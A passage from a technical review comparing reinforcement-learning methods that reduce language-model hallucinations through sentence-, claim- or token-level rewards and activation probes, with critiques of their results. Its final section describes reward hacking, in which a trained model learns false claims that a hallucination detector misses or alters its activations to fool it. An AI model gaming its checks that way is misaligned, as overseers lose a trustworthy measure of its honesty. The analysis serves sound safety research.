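| Untrained | 0.638 | 9.13 | 20.91 | 0.639 | 4.57 | 17.65 |
| Response | 0.651 | 8.09 | 20.24 | 0.647 | 3.61 | 15.88 |
| Sentence | 0.655 | 7.88 | 19.68 | 0.669 | 5.27 | 17.06 |
| Statement | 0.668 | 7.30 | 17.54 | 0.686 | 6.23 | 17.30 |

The response reward alone accounts for 0.013 of Qwen's total gain of 0.030 (43%), but only 0.008 of Llama's 0.047 (17%).

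The scores also mean different things for the two models, because Qwen became more accurate partly by attempting less. With statement rewards, it gave 16–20% fewer correct facts on all three tests, and the share of biography questions it answered fell from 73% to 59%. Llama gave 36% more correct facts on HotpotQA and only 2% fewer on biographies. It also gave more correct facts on every test with statement rewards than with the response reward, which is the best evidence here that finer rewards can reduce errors without simply making a model more cautious. The reward values do not explain Qwen's caution, since its reward penalties were milder than Llama's. However, its KL penalty was five times weaker, so it was freer to move away from its original behaviour.

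The ranking depends somewhat on the averaging method. FactScore averages the accuracy of individual responses. If all the facts in Llama's biographies are pooled instead, 58% are correct before training, 63% after training with the response-level reward, and 61% with either of the finer-grained rewards.

The paper reports no repeated runs or error bars, and two of the test sets contain only 256 and 191 questions. The difference of 0.004 between response-level and sentence-level rewards for Qwen could easily be due to chance. The consistent order across two models is more convincing.

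Even if the differences are real, they may not come from locating errors. All the runs used generalised advantage estimation with $\lambda = 0.95$, which can weaken a late reward before it reaches early tokens, and statement rewards are less affected because they arrive sooner. Chan and colleagues had found that even dividing the reward equally among all tokens could improve on a single final reward, so the experiment needed a control run that spread the response's total reward evenly over its statements. Without that control, it cannot separate the effect of identifying the wrong statements from the effect of giving rewards earlier.

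The choice of judge also mattered. With other models as fixed judges, Llama's average score ranged from 0.663 to 0.679, compared with 0.686 when it judged itself. With two of these judges, it wrote only about 6 or 7 correct facts per biography, down from nearly 18. Qwen did no better when it judged itself during training than when a frozen copy of Qwen was the judge. Wen and colleagues warn that a model that checks itself might approve its own errors. They evaluated the results with a separate, much larger model, so the reported scores do not depend on the policy's judgments of its own output.

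### Reversing the advantage of false sentences

RLFH uses PPO to carry each reward back to the tokens before it. Li and Ng's FSPO uses GRPO and changes the advantages directly. It targets the reasoning a model writes before its final answer.

Li and Ng argue that reasoning models hallucinate more, citing comparisons such as DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1. R1 scored lower than V3 on TruthfulQA (45.2% against 53.0% truthful answers) and on HaluEval (51.8% against 70.6%), which tests whether a model can tell a correct answer from a hallucinated one. Li and Ng read 200 HaluEval cases that V3 got right and R1 got wrong, and traced most of R1's errors to a faulty reasoning step. In the next largest group, the reasoning was right but the final answer did not match it.

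HaluEval scores need careful interpretation. Guessing between two answers would score 50%, but a 7-billion-parameter model that imitates R1 scored 11.6%, and the ordinary Qwen model it was compared with scored 38.4%. Scores this low suggest that the models often failed to return a usable choice or that something systematically biased them towards the wrong answer, neither of which is quite the same as inventing a fact.

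FSPO splits the reasoning into $N$ sentences, and a small verifier compares each one with passages supplied with the question. Sentence $j$ receives $s_j = 1$ if the passages entail it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 if they do neither. The reward for the response is

$$R = R_{\text{answer}} + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} s_j,$$

where $R_{\text{answer}}$ is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. GRPO turns these rewards into an advantage $A$ for each response, and FSPO then keeps or reverses its sign for each sentence. Li and Ng write the rule as a list of cases, but it reduces to

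$$\hat A_t = \begin{cases} |A| & \text{if } s_j = 1 \\ -|A| & \text{if } s_j = -1 \\ A & \text{if } s_j = 0 \end{cases}$$

for every token $t$ in sentence $j$.

If the flawed Turing answer has an advantage of −0.77, the sentence with the wrong year keeps that value, but the five true sentences now receive +0.77 instead of being penalised for the error. The false sentence would not be rewarded even if it appeared in a response with a positive advantage.

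The rule's drawback is that updates to irrelevant text no longer cancel the way they do under the ordinary policy gradient. In the earlier group of three clean and five flawed Turing answers, suppose all eight contain the same sentence about King's College. The updates to that sentence cancel under GRPO, but under FSPO its advantages add up to about 7.7, so training makes it more likely even if it contributes nothing to the answer. This could encourage padding with supported sentences, but Li and Ng found that FSPO and GRPO produced responses of similar length.

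The size of the signal is also odd, because it depends on how far the response's score is from the group average, not on how serious the error is. The same false sentence receives a large penalty in the group's best response and almost none in an average one.

### When the response has no advantage

Li and Ng claim that the gradient is "strictly non-zero" whenever the evidence supports or contradicts at least one sentence, even if the final answer is wrong. They argue that this lets training escape the state in their third theorem, where a policy always gives the same wrong answer.

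FSPO's rule contradicts this. If $A = 0$, then $|A|$ and $-|A|$ are also 0, and no sentence receives a signal. This happens whenever a response's reward equals the group average. For example, eight responses might all have the wrong final answer, and each might contain four supported sentences, one neutral and one contradicted. Every reward is then $0 + (4-1)/6 = 0.5$, every advantage is 0, and the eight contradicted sentences have no effect on the model. The policy in the theorem is an extreme version of this case. Its rollouts are all identical, so they all get the same reward, and FSPO gives no signal to change the policy.

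The claim is partly true, because the graded factual term should make exact ties much rarer than a right-or-wrong reward would. But plain GRPO with the same reward would have this benefit too. To guarantee a signal for every false sentence, the method would need a penalty that does not depend on $A$.

### Results for FSPO and later tests

Li and Ng trained on 2,000 questions with evidence and about 8,000 mathematics problems, using ordinary GRPO for the mathematics. The table shows scores before and after training, and higher is better in every case.

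| Model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | HalluQA (Chinese) | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 38.2 → 58.4 | 48.0 → 83.0 | 39.5 → 52.0 | 35.7 → 75.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.7 → 54.0 | 38.4 → 64.7 | 32.0 → 50.0 | 51.6 → 74.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 26.4 → 41.1 | 36.7 → 67.1 | 12.2 → 42.0 | 33.1 → 68.3 |

These gains combine the effects of reinforcement learning in general, the new data and the sentence-level rule. A test on Qwen2.5-7B-Base compares FSPO with two versions of GRPO, one trained on final answers and one trained on the full reward, including the factual term. The second comparison isolates the effect of the sign rule. FSPO beat both versions on HaluEval and MATH-500, but the paper shows this only as curves, for one model and without repeated runs. HaluEval accuracy improved as the factual training data grew to 2,000 questions, but was lower with 4,000 or 8,000.

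Other groups have not found a clear advantage for FSPO. *FARCA* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares FSPO with GRPO rewarded only for format and correct answers, using two 3-billion-parameter models. FSPO scored lower in seven of eight comparisons on hallucination tests. On TruthfulQA, Qwen2.5-3B reached 35.5% with FSPO and 42.6% with GRPO. The researchers were testing their own method, so they had less reason to tune FSPO carefully, and their models were smaller than those in the original study. Still, the original gains do not seem to carry over easily to other setups.

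They also tested a later method, *FaithRL* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026), which penalises unsupported reasoning steps but preserves credit for valid steps in a failed attempt. Its average on the four hallucination tests was only 0.3 to 0.4 points above GRPO's. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) describes a different method, also named FaithRL, for small reasoning models that answer from a supplied text. It combines scores from a model that judges individual steps with a signal obtained by cutting the reasoning short and sampling it again.

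### Using the model's other responses as the check

All these methods need evidence for each question, but some errors may be detectable without it. Zhang and colleagues showed in 2023 that models often recognise their own false claims when asked about them separately. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, looked for the same pattern in newer models. They gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct 2,500 mathematics problems and had a much larger model find the first mistake in each failed attempt. If the mistake was factual, the larger model rewrote it as a standalone question, which Qwen then tried to answer.

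Of all attempts, 66.3% were correct and 22.8% failed on something that Qwen got right when asked separately, which is about two thirds of the failures. Only 3.8% came from a gap in its knowledge, and the rest contradicted the problem or an earlier step. With a different judge, the share of failures involving known facts was 59%. "Facts" here include arithmetic. In one example, the model correctly lists the proper divisors of 220 but adds them up to 304 instead of 284. These proportions may be quite different for dates and names, which a small model often does not know at all.

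If a model usually gets a fact right, its other responses to the same prompt can expose an occasional mistake. GRPO already samples such responses, so the method of Hu and colleagues, SSC-GRPO, compares each reasoning step with every other response in the group. The policy itself decides whether the other response entails the step (+1), contradicts it (−1) or does neither (0). The score for step $k$ of response $i$ is

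$$c_{i,k} = \sum_{j \neq i} \alpha_j\, \text{SC}_{i,k \leftarrow j},$$

where $\text{SC}_{i,k \leftarrow j}$ is the verdict from response $j$, and $\alpha_j$ is 0.8 if response $j$ reached the right answer and 0.2 if it did not.

Suppose six of eight answers give Turing's birth year as 1912 and are otherwise correct, while two give 1911. The false claim in either of those two scores $-6 \times 0.8 + 0.2 = -4.6$. If instead seven answers give 1911 and only one gives 1912, the false year scores $6 \times 0.2 - 0.8 = 0.4$ and the true one scores $-7 \times 0.2 = -1.4$. The method therefore works only for facts that the model gets right fairly often.

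SSC-GRPO uses these scores to adjust the advantage of each step slightly. If $z_{i,k}$ is the standard score of the step within its response, the method multiplies the advantage $A_i$ by

$$w_{i,k} = \text{clip}\big(1 + 0.05\,\text{sgn}(A_i)\, z_{i,k},\ 0.8,\ 1.2\big).$$

A step one standard deviation below the average for its response has a weight of 0.95 if the response did well and 1.05 if it did badly. Unlike FSPO, the method never reverses the sign of the advantage, so a false step in a successful response still becomes more likely, but by a little less than the other steps. A response with zero advantage gives no signal either.

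Hu and colleagues compared their method with GRPO and with their own rerun of FSPO under the same settings:

| Model | Test | Untrained | GRPO | FSPO | SSC-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | HaluEval | 48.00 | 51.08 | 54.32 | 52.42 |
| | TruthfulQA | 18.54 | 19.58 | 18.72 | 21.17 |
| | HotpotQA | 9.06 | 9.72 | 10.94 | 10.58 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | HaluEval | 65.00 | 69.80 | 73.42 | 71.12 |
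| | TruthfulQA | 45.90 | 54.46 | 49.08 | 55.32 |
| | HotpotQA | 16.40 | 17.80 | 18.73 | 19.46 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | HaluEval | 65.34 | 69.80 | 68.90 | 71.36 |
| | TruthfulQA | 35.50 | 40.27 | 41.13 | 42.84 |
| | HotpotQA | 15.72 | 23.78 | 25.22 | 24.34 |

FSPO beat GRPO in six of these nine comparisons, a better result than with the 3-billion-parameter models, but it lost 5.4 points on TruthfulQA with Qwen3-4B-Instruct. SSC-GRPO beat GRPO in all nine, by 0.6 to 2.6 points. The researchers ran each evaluation twice but do not report repeated training runs, so any single difference of this size is uncertain.

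Errors on known facts fell from 22.8% to 16.9% of attempts after training with SSC-GRPO. The paper gives no such figure for plain GRPO, which also raised accuracy considerably, so the fall may not be due to the step weights. The policy is also an imperfect judge of contradictions. GPT-4.1 agreed with only 71% of the contradictions that the base model reported and 76% of those that the instruct model reported. The small weights limit the harm from such errors, and presumably the benefit of correct verdicts too.

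### Which words in the claim are wrong

Checking a claim can show that it contains an error, but not which word is wrong. The illustration in Wen and colleagues' paper includes the sentence "He is an American computer scientist" about Turing. Only "American" is wrong, but RLFH puts the penalty on "scientist". With Llama's settings, an informativeness of 4 and a value network that has learned nothing, "scientist" receives −2.2 and "American", two words earlier, receives −1.99. A good value network would predict the penalty as soon as "American" appears, which would move most of the penalty to that word. PPO therefore still has to assign the penalty to the right token, as it does with a single final reward, but among half a dozen tokens instead of a hundred.

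Some of the penalty on the rest of the claim is justified. If the model gets Turing's birth year wrong a quarter of the time, the words "Turing was born in" lead to an average truth reward of $0.75 \times 0.2 - 0.25 \times 2.2 = -0.4$. This average should influence whether the model gives a year at all, while the penalty on the year should influence which year it gives. A reward at the end of the claim mixes these two signals unless the value network separates them.

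Methods based on GRPO have no value network, so every word in a sentence shares one verdict. This is worse when the sentence contains several facts. "Turing was born in 1911 and studied at King's College" is half right, but FSPO has to treat it as one unit. Xie and colleagues found such mixtures to be common in reasoning about questions that combine several facts. Their method, FARCA, has GPT-4o extract the individual facts from each sentence and identify the words each one came from. A verifier then gives each fact a score $r$ from −1 to 1, and the words behind it receive the advantage

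$$\bar A = (1 - w)\,A + w\, r\, |A|.$$

The weight $w$ measures how much to trust the verdict. To calculate it, FARCA removes the most relevant sentence from the evidence and runs the verifier again. If the score hardly changes, the verdict probably did not depend on that sentence, and $w$ is low. In a pilot study with three verifiers, verdicts that depended more on the key evidence were more often correct.

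The weight averaged 0.51 in training, so the correction is fairly weak. Suppose a response has an advantage of 1.29 and the verifier gives a false claim in it a score of −0.9. With $w = 0.5$, the claim's words receive $0.645 - 0.58 = +0.06$, so the method nearly cancels the reward for the error but doesn't penalise it. Only 10.7% of the text spans that FARCA linked to facts ended up with an advantage of the opposite sign to their response's. The correction is also proportional to $|A|$, so it disappears when the response's advantage is zero, as in FSPO.

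When the researchers gave every word in a sentence the average advantage of its facts, the mean score on four hallucination tests fell from 25.36 to 24.40. Treating every verdict as fully reliable lowered the score by about as much. Both results suggest a modest benefit, but other results in the paper are a reason for caution. FARCA uses ordinary GRPO on mathematics problems, yet Qwen2.5-3B scored 63.2% on MATH-500 when trained with FARCA and 53.2% when trained with GRPO alone. More precise credit for facts in other prompts would be a surprising explanation for the ten-point gap, so the runs may have differed in some other way.

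A reward can be applied only to the tokens that state claims and still give every claim the same credit. In *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026), a model writes a list of claims with a confidence for each. The reward is the sum of $z_k - \epsilon$ over the claims, where $z_k$ is 1 for a correct claim and 0 for a wrong one, and $\epsilon$ is a small penalty per claim. Training applies this total only to the tokens that state the claims, which protects the confidence estimates from the update. The five true claims about Turing and the false one would therefore all receive the same total. *BALTO* instead marks only the wrong part of a false claim, such as a figure of 11.4% in a sentence about falling revenue.

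### What the checks cost

The cost depends mostly on how many parts the method checks and what does the checking. Suppose each answer about Turing has six sentences with one claim each. RLFH needs only one answer per prompt, while the other methods compare several, here eight:

| Method | Checks for one prompt |
|---|---|
| RLFH | 13 calls to the policy: 1 to extract statements, 6 to verify them and 6 to rate their informativeness |
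| FSPO | 48 calls to a small verifier |
| FARCA | 48 calls to GPT-4o and 96 to a small verifier |
| SSC-GRPO | 336 one-word judgements by the policy |

A small trained reward model takes even less compute. Wu and colleagues estimate that their three reward models added only about 1% to training time on the question-answering task, although they first had to pay for annotations. RLFH took about three hours on eight GPUs. SSC-GRPO lengthened the average training step from 44 to 65 seconds for Qwen3-4B-Base and from 65 to 92 seconds for the instruct model.

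These figures leave out most of the work of finding evidence. FSPO and FARCA trained on questions that came with the relevant Wikipedia passages, and RLFH searched a fixed copy of Wikipedia. For ordinary requests, a method would have to search the web for each claim or collect pages for each prompt in advance, as Chen and colleagues did. SSC-GRPO avoids the search, but only by giving up on facts the model does not know.

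## Penalising only the tokens that are wrong

FSPO penalises every word of a false sentence, and its penalty disappears when the response's advantage is zero. *BALTO* avoids both problems by giving each token its own advantage, regardless of the response's overall score. This requires a verifier that can identify the wrong words, and training suffers badly if the verifier flags too many correct ones.

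### From a checked claim to a token advantage

BALTO trains models that answer from supplied documents. It processes each response in five steps:

1. A verifier, the language model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, extracts the claims that contain something checkable, such as a name, number, date or relation.
2. It compares each claim with the documents. A claim counts as false if they contradict it or don't contain it.
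3. For each false claim, it copies out the shortest piece of text that contains the error. If it cannot isolate one, the whole claim counts as the error.
4. A program finds these pieces in the response and works out which tokens they cover.
5. The program labels a token −1 if it is part of an error, +1 if it belongs to a supported claim and 0 otherwise. The correct words in a false claim get 0.

The verifier carries out the first three steps in a single call. If a response has $N^-$ wrong tokens and $N^+$ tokens in supported claims, the advantage of token $t$ is

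$$A_t = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the token is wrong} \\ N^-/N^+ & \text{if it belongs to a supported claim} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

For the Turing answer, this gives:

| Tokens | Number | Advantage of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wrong year | 2 | −1 | −2 |
| The rest of the false claim | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| The five true claims | 30 | +0.067 | +2 |
| Everything else | 64 | 0 | 0 |

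The advantages sum to zero whenever the response contains at least one supported claim. This balance is meant to prevent both excessive caution and padding. The total bonus is always $N^-$, so adding safe facts only divides it into smaller shares.

Oddly, true claims are rewarded more in a worse answer. If ten tokens were wrong instead of two, each of the 30 true tokens would receive +0.33. In a response with no errors, every advantage is zero, so an answer that omits the Polish work on Enigma but makes no false claim has no effect on the model.

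The penalty also falls on "19", even though the correct year contains the same token. This should do little harm, since an update barely changes a token's probability when it is already close to 1.

BALTO uses these advantages in PPO's clipped objective and divides the sum by the number of tokens labelled −1 or +1, which is 32 here. Each token of the year has a weight of −1/32. In the earlier group of eight answers, GRPO gave the flawed answer an advantage of −0.77 and divided by its 100 tokens, so BALTO's penalty on each of the year's tokens is about four times as strong. That penalty also doesn't depend on the other seven answers, so a group in which every answer contains an error still produces a full update.

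### Why earlier tokens escape the blame

A standard policy gradient method would treat the −1 as a reward, not as an advantage, and credit each token with the sum of the rewards from that token onwards. Suppose the year is tokens 20 and 21, and no other token earns a reward. The first 20 tokens then each have a sum of −2, token 21 has −1 and the last 79 have 0. The 19 tokens before the year are therefore penalised too, and if they had no influence on the error, this only adds noise.

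BALTO omits the sum, in effect treating each token as if it had no influence on later ones. This removes the noise, but also any signal about earlier choices that caused the error.

The words "Turing was born in" are correct in themselves, so they receive 0 when the year that follows is wrong, and 0 or a small bonus when it is right. If the model doesn't know when Turing was born, penalising "1911" mostly shifts probability to other years, nearly all of which are also wrong. It would be better for the model to learn not to start the clause. The same problem arises when a model writes "for example" in a summary of a document that gives no example. It then has to invent one, but only the invented example is penalised.

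This loss is probably smaller in BALTO's experiments, where the documents usually contain the right answer and the model can learn to copy it. It would matter more for questions answered from memory. *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (2025), an analysis of human-marked errors, notes that tokens before and after an error may also help predict it. This is a reason to be careful about ignoring the earlier tokens, although it does not prove that they cause the error.

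Wu and colleagues, who estimate a token's influence by replacing it with padding, also add each token's reward only to that token's advantage. But they keep GRPO's advantage for the whole response, so the result still affects earlier tokens' advantages. *BALTO* suggests, but does not test, another way to restore this link by using its token values as rewards in PPO. This would bring back the sum and the value function, and the advantages might no longer balance.

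### What the variance theorem covers

The paper's main theoretical result says that BALTO's updates are less noisy than GRPO's if errors are rare enough. Let $g_t = \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ be the gradient for token $t$. Before clipping and division by length, the updates from one response are

$$\hat g_{\text{GRPO}} = A \sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t, \qquad \hat g_{\text{BALTO}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} A_t\, g_t.$$

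The theorem considers responses of a fixed length $T$ and a reward of 1 for a clean response and 0 for a flawed one. It makes two assumptions about responses with the same reward and the same token labels:

- All token gradients have the same covariance matrix, and the covariance between two different tokens is that matrix multiplied by a correlation coefficient.
- The average correlation between different tokens is not negative.

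If $\sigma^2$ is the total variance of one token's gradient, then

$$V_{\text{GRPO}} \ge T\sigma^2, \qquad V_{\text{BALTO}} \le 4\,\mathbb{E}\big[(N^-)^2\big]\,\sigma^2.$$

BALTO therefore has the lower variance if $4\,\mathbb{E}[(N^-)^2] < T$. If every response had 100 tokens and two were wrong, the bounds would be $16\sigma^2$ for BALTO and $100\sigma^2$ for GRPO. At this length, the condition holds for up to four wrong tokens per response.

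The condition becomes harder to meet as responses get longer, because it squares the number of errors. If 2.77% of tokens are wrong, the average in BALTO's pilot study, the condition fails for responses longer than about 326 tokens. BALTO may still be less noisy beyond that length, since its bound allows for the worst possible correlations.

The theorem also covers only part of the noise, the variation among responses with the same reward and labels. The paper acknowledges that the theorem does not compare total variance. It also does not compare the noise with the size of the useful signal, and a method that hardly updated the model would have very low variance but learn almost nothing. The same problem affects the paper's measurements on one dataset. The average gradient norm was 0.020 for BALTO and between 0.145 and 0.214 for the other methods, but smaller gradients are expected when most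 advantages are zero.

### Results against GRPO and FSPO

*BALTO* compares the methods on three datasets. ConFiQA supplies documents with altered facts and tests whether the model follows the documents instead of its memory, so an answer can be correct on this dataset but false in reality. RAGTruth covers several kinds of document-based tasks, and FinLLM-Eval contains financial questions with many figures.

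The comparison methods are GRPO with a binary reward for error-free responses, GRPO with a graded reward based on the share of correct claims, and FSPO. In the table, "clean" is the percentage of responses without a false claim. "Detailed" is the percentage with at least as many claims as the untrained model's response to the same prompt.

| Model and method | ConFiQA: clean | ConFiQA: detailed | RAGTruth: clean | RAGTruth: detailed | FinLLM-Eval: clean | FinLLM-Eval: detailed |
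|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 68.2 | – | 40.4 | – | 34.6 | – |
| Binary GRPO | 92.8 | 93.5 | 89.8 | 55.6 | 90.2 | 39.1 |
| Graded GRPO | 94.5 | 95.2 | 92.0 | 73.8 | 91.7 | 51.1 |
| FSPO | 94.8 | 97.3 | 73.1 | 84.9 | 59.4 | 82.0 |
| BALTO | 97.5 | 96.2 | 98.4 | 71.1 | 92.5 | 57.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 80.3 | – | 62.2 | – | 57.1 | – |
| Binary GRPO | 97.8 | 96.3 | 89.8 | 21.3 | 82.0 | 23.3 |
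| Graded GRPO | 88.0 | 92.8 | 93.1 | 50.9 | 78.2 | 43.6 |
| FSPO | 95.8 | 98.5 | 87.3 | 57.3 | 77.4 | 42.9 |
| BALTO | 99.0 | 96.2 | 94.0 | 56.7 | 88.7 | 42.1 |

BALTO has the highest number of clean responses in all six comparisons. Among the trained models, it also has the highest product of the two percentages, beating the next best method by an average of 2.7 points. Some of its leads are very small. The FinLLM-Eval percentages in the table are all consistent with a test set of 133 questions. If that is its size, BALTO's lead over graded GRPO with Qwen3-8B (92.5% against 91.7%) is a single response. The paper reports no repeated training runs.

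On FinLLM-Eval, 57.9% of the responses from Qwen3-8B trained with BALTO were at least as detailed as the untrained model's. This percentage counts responses and doesn't measure how much content was lost. It is compatible with no loss of detail, because if the untrained model answered the same questions again, its second answer would have at least as many claims as its first only a little over half the time. For Qwen3-4B the share was 42.1%, which suggests that training made its answers shorter.

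The same issue distorts the comparison with the untrained models. The paper gives them 100% for detail because it compares their responses with those same responses. Untrained Qwen3-4B therefore has a combined score of 57.1 on FinLLM-Eval, compared with 37.3 for BALTO, and 62.2 on RAGTruth, compared with 53.3. A fair comparison would use a second set of responses from the untrained models, which would lower their scores considerably.

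As with HARPO, the verifier used in training also produced these percentages. On this measure, BALTO's Qwen3-8B even beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on ConFiQA and RAGTruth, but only Qwen had trained on the verifier's verdicts. Measures that do not use the verifier are therefore especially useful:

- On ConFiQA, a program checked answers by matching text. Qwen3-8B scored 80.2% with BALTO, 74.4% with graded GRPO and 66.4% with FSPO. For Qwen3-4B, the gap between BALTO and graded GRPO was only 0.8 points.
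- On a fourth dataset, MT-RAG, the ROUGE-L score for overlap with reference answers was 28.4 for BALTO, 26.3 for graded GRPO and 23.6 before training.
- A separate model, DeepSeek-V3.2, compared BALTO's responses with each rival's on RAGTruth and FinLLM-Eval. The rivals won less than half the time in 11 of 12 comparisons. The exception was graded GRPO on FinLLM-Eval with Qwen3-4B, which won 57.7%.

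DeepSeek-V3.2 could also declare a tie, which apparently counted as no win for the rival, so a rival's score slightly below 50% may not mean that BALTO won more often. Graded GRPO's 57.7% is a clear win either way, and suggests that the judge favoured something in those answers that the claim counts don't measure.

### Ablations and verifier errors

The paper also reports results for Qwen3-8B trained with altered versions of the method. The combined score here is the product of the clean and detailed percentages on FinLLM-Eval.

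| Version | Clean | Detailed | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BALTO | 92.5 | 57.9 | 53.6 |
| No bonus for true claims | 78.2 | 36.1 | 28.2 |
| Fixed bonus of 0.3 per true token | 40.6 | 62.4 | 25.3 |
| Fixed bonus of 1 per true token | 49.6 | 77.4 | 38.4 |
| Half the balanced bonus | 87.5 | 43.4 | 38.0 |
| Twice the balanced bonus | 90.2 | 54.1 | 48.8 |
| Penalty on the whole false claim | 82.4 | 46.8 | 38.6 |
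| 20% of wrong tokens missed | 87.5 | 55.7 | 48.7 |
| 20% of true tokens labelled wrong | 76.5 | 43.4 | 33.2 |

Without the small bonus, answers became less detailed and less accurate. A fixed bonus of 0.3 is too large. In the Turing answer, it would add up to +9 and outweigh the penalty of −2. On FinLLM-Eval, it left the model only slightly more accurate than before training.

Penalising the whole false claim lowered the combined score by 15 points, which is the paper's best evidence that locating the exact error helps. In the Turing answer, that version would penalise the four correct words around the year and also triple the bonus for true claims to keep the balance. The experiment therefore changes the strength of the update as well as which tokens it affects.

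The tests in the last two rows add very different amounts of noise, which may help explain why false alarms appear to do much more damage than missed errors. In the Turing answer, 20% of the wrong tokens is less than half a token on average, while 20% of the true tokens is six. If those six were penalised along with the two real errors, three quarters of the penalties would fall on true text.

People checked the verifier's work on 90 samples, 30 from each dataset. Of the claims it flagged as hallucinated, 81.3% actually were, and it caught 92.4% of all the hallucinated claims. Within the claims it flagged correctly, 94.6% of the tokens it marked were wrong. *BALTO* estimates that marking the exact errors adds only about 1% to training time, since the verifier has to identify each error anyway.

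The 18.7% of flags that were wrong is not comparable with the 20% in the ablation, because the first is a share of flagged claims and the second is a share of true tokens. Suppose 100 of 600 claims are false, as in the Turing answer. The verifier would catch 92 of them and wrongly flag about 21 of the 500 true claims, or 4%, which is far less noise than in the ablation.

As the model improves, a larger share of the verifier's penalties falls on true text. If only 1 claim in 100 were false and the verifier still flagged 4% of true claims, about four fifths of its penalties would fall on true text. The verifier's precision at the start of training is therefore a poor guide to its precision at the end.

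Ninety samples is also a small test of the verifier, and a much larger one would be possible with RAGTruth. *CORTEX* (2026), a paper on detecting hallucinations, describes RAGTruth as the only public benchmark for answers based on retrieved text with human-marked errors precise enough for token-level evaluation. The benchmark's question-answering part alone has 5,934 samples.

### Detectors that read internal activations

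BALTO's verifier compares a finished response with documents. An alternative that takes less compute is to use the model's activations while it generates the response. These are lists of numbers that the model computes at each token, and they contain information about the text so far. A small classifier called a probe can learn to predict from them whether the token is part of a hallucination.

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, built such detectors for names, dates, citations and similar details. They chose these because each has clear boundaries in the text, whereas extracting claims usually means rewording them. The simplest version gives token $t$ the probability

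$$p_t = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{h}_t + b),$$

where $\mathbf{h}_t$ contains the activations from a layer near the end of the network, and training sets $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$. This adds almost no computation. A stronger version also trains small additions to the model's own layers, known as LoRA adapters.

The training labels came from Claude 4 Sonnet, which searched the web and marked each detail as supported, unsupported or impossible to settle. The last two counted as hallucinations. In "born in 2002", however, perhaps only the final "02" is wrong. Obeso and colleagues therefore combined two losses:

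$$(1-\omega)\sum_t w_t\,\ell(y_t, p_t) + \omega \sum_s \ell\big(y_s, \max_{t \in s} p_t\big).$$

Here $\ell$ is the usual loss for yes-or-no predictions, $y$ is the label, $s$ is a marked piece of text, and $w_t$ gives its tokens ten times the weight of other text. The first part trains the detector to give a high score to every token of a hallucinated detail. The second requires a high score on only one of those tokens, but still requires low scores on every token of a supported detail. During training, $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1, which lets the detector concentrate on the most informative token, so it could learn to flag "11" and ignore "19".

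For long answers by Llama-3.3-70B, the simple probe scored a randomly chosen hallucinated detail higher than a supported one 87% of the time. The figure was 90% for the stronger version and 71% for semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning varies between repeated answers. Probes trained on one model worked nearly as well on text from other models, so they do not depend entirely on the activations of the model that wrote the text.

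These numbers are less impressive for individual decisions. With a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of supported details, the stronger probe caught 72% of the hallucinated ones. When the team made a model stop and abstain as soon as a token's score was too high, hallucinations fell meaningfully only when the model also lost about half of its correct answers.

The labels are imperfect. A human annotator agreed with Claude on 84% of 50 details. In a test with errors inserted into Wikipedia passages, Claude found 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged details. The detector also focuses on details that are wrong in themselves, so it may miss a false relation between two real people.

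A token detector like this could supply BALTO's labels, but its 10% false alarm rate is half the 20% rate that did so much damage in the ablation. With a higher threshold, the detector would raise fewer false alarms but miss more errors.

### Using the detectors as rewards

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used probes for training in a different way. A token-level detector finds the likely error, but the reward goes to a short follow-up text in which the model deals with it. They trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google, in four stages:

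1. The model writes a long answer. One probe finds the details that can be checked, and another estimates whether each is hallucinated.
2. If the estimate is at least 0.7, the model sees the flagged detail in a separate prompt. It can keep, retract or correct it, and writes a passage of about 180 tokens doing so.
3. Two further probes, one for corrections and one for retractions, estimate whether the passage solves the problem. This estimate is the reward, after checks for readability and relevance. A retraction can earn at most about two thirds as much as a correction.
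4. Reinforcement learning compares 32 such passages for each flagged detail.

The probes were trained on nearly 5 million details that Gemini 2.5 Pro had checked with web search. Using the trained probes to compute the rewards for 300 training steps cost about $3,818, compared with an estimated $344,064 for using Gemini throughout.

The headline result is a 58% reduction in hallucinations. Only 10 percentage points of this came from the trained model's ordinary answers, which had about 15.8 hallucinated details each, down from 17.5. Another 35 points came from inserting corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate, and the last 13 came from the errors those corrections resolved. The 58% reduction also required keeping the detector running and choosing the best of 32 corrections each time. Even without training, Gemma had about 31% fewer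 hallucinations with the detector and inserted corrections.

After training, the model's ordinary answers averaged 63.4 checkable details, compared with 63.6 before, so it did not simply write less. However, it became too quick to change or remove true details that the detector wrongly flagged. The untrained model kept these details 29–44% of the time, but the trained model almost never did. This is probably because the published reward rules give points for good corrections and retractions but list none for keeping a true claim. The problem affected about one true detail per answer, and the 58% figure already counts it as a loss.

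### When the detector becomes the target

A model can earn a better score from a hallucination detector by making fewer errors or by making errors that the detector misses. Before training, the detector may be accurate because certain activations or phrases usually accompany false claims. Training reinforces whatever raises the reward, so the model can learn to make false claims without those activations or phrases. If the detector reads the activations of the model being trained, the model can change them while still writing the same false text.

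Prasad and colleagues blocked that second route by calculating rewards from a frozen copy of the original model, which reads the new text. The policy could still learn wording that misleads the frozen copy, but the evidence suggests that it mostly learned the intended behaviour. With inserted corrections and no selection among several attempts, the share of correctly detected errors that the model fixed or properly retracted rose from about 21% to 56%, as graded by Gemini. Gemini had also labelled the probes' training data, so its grades and the probes could share some mistakes.

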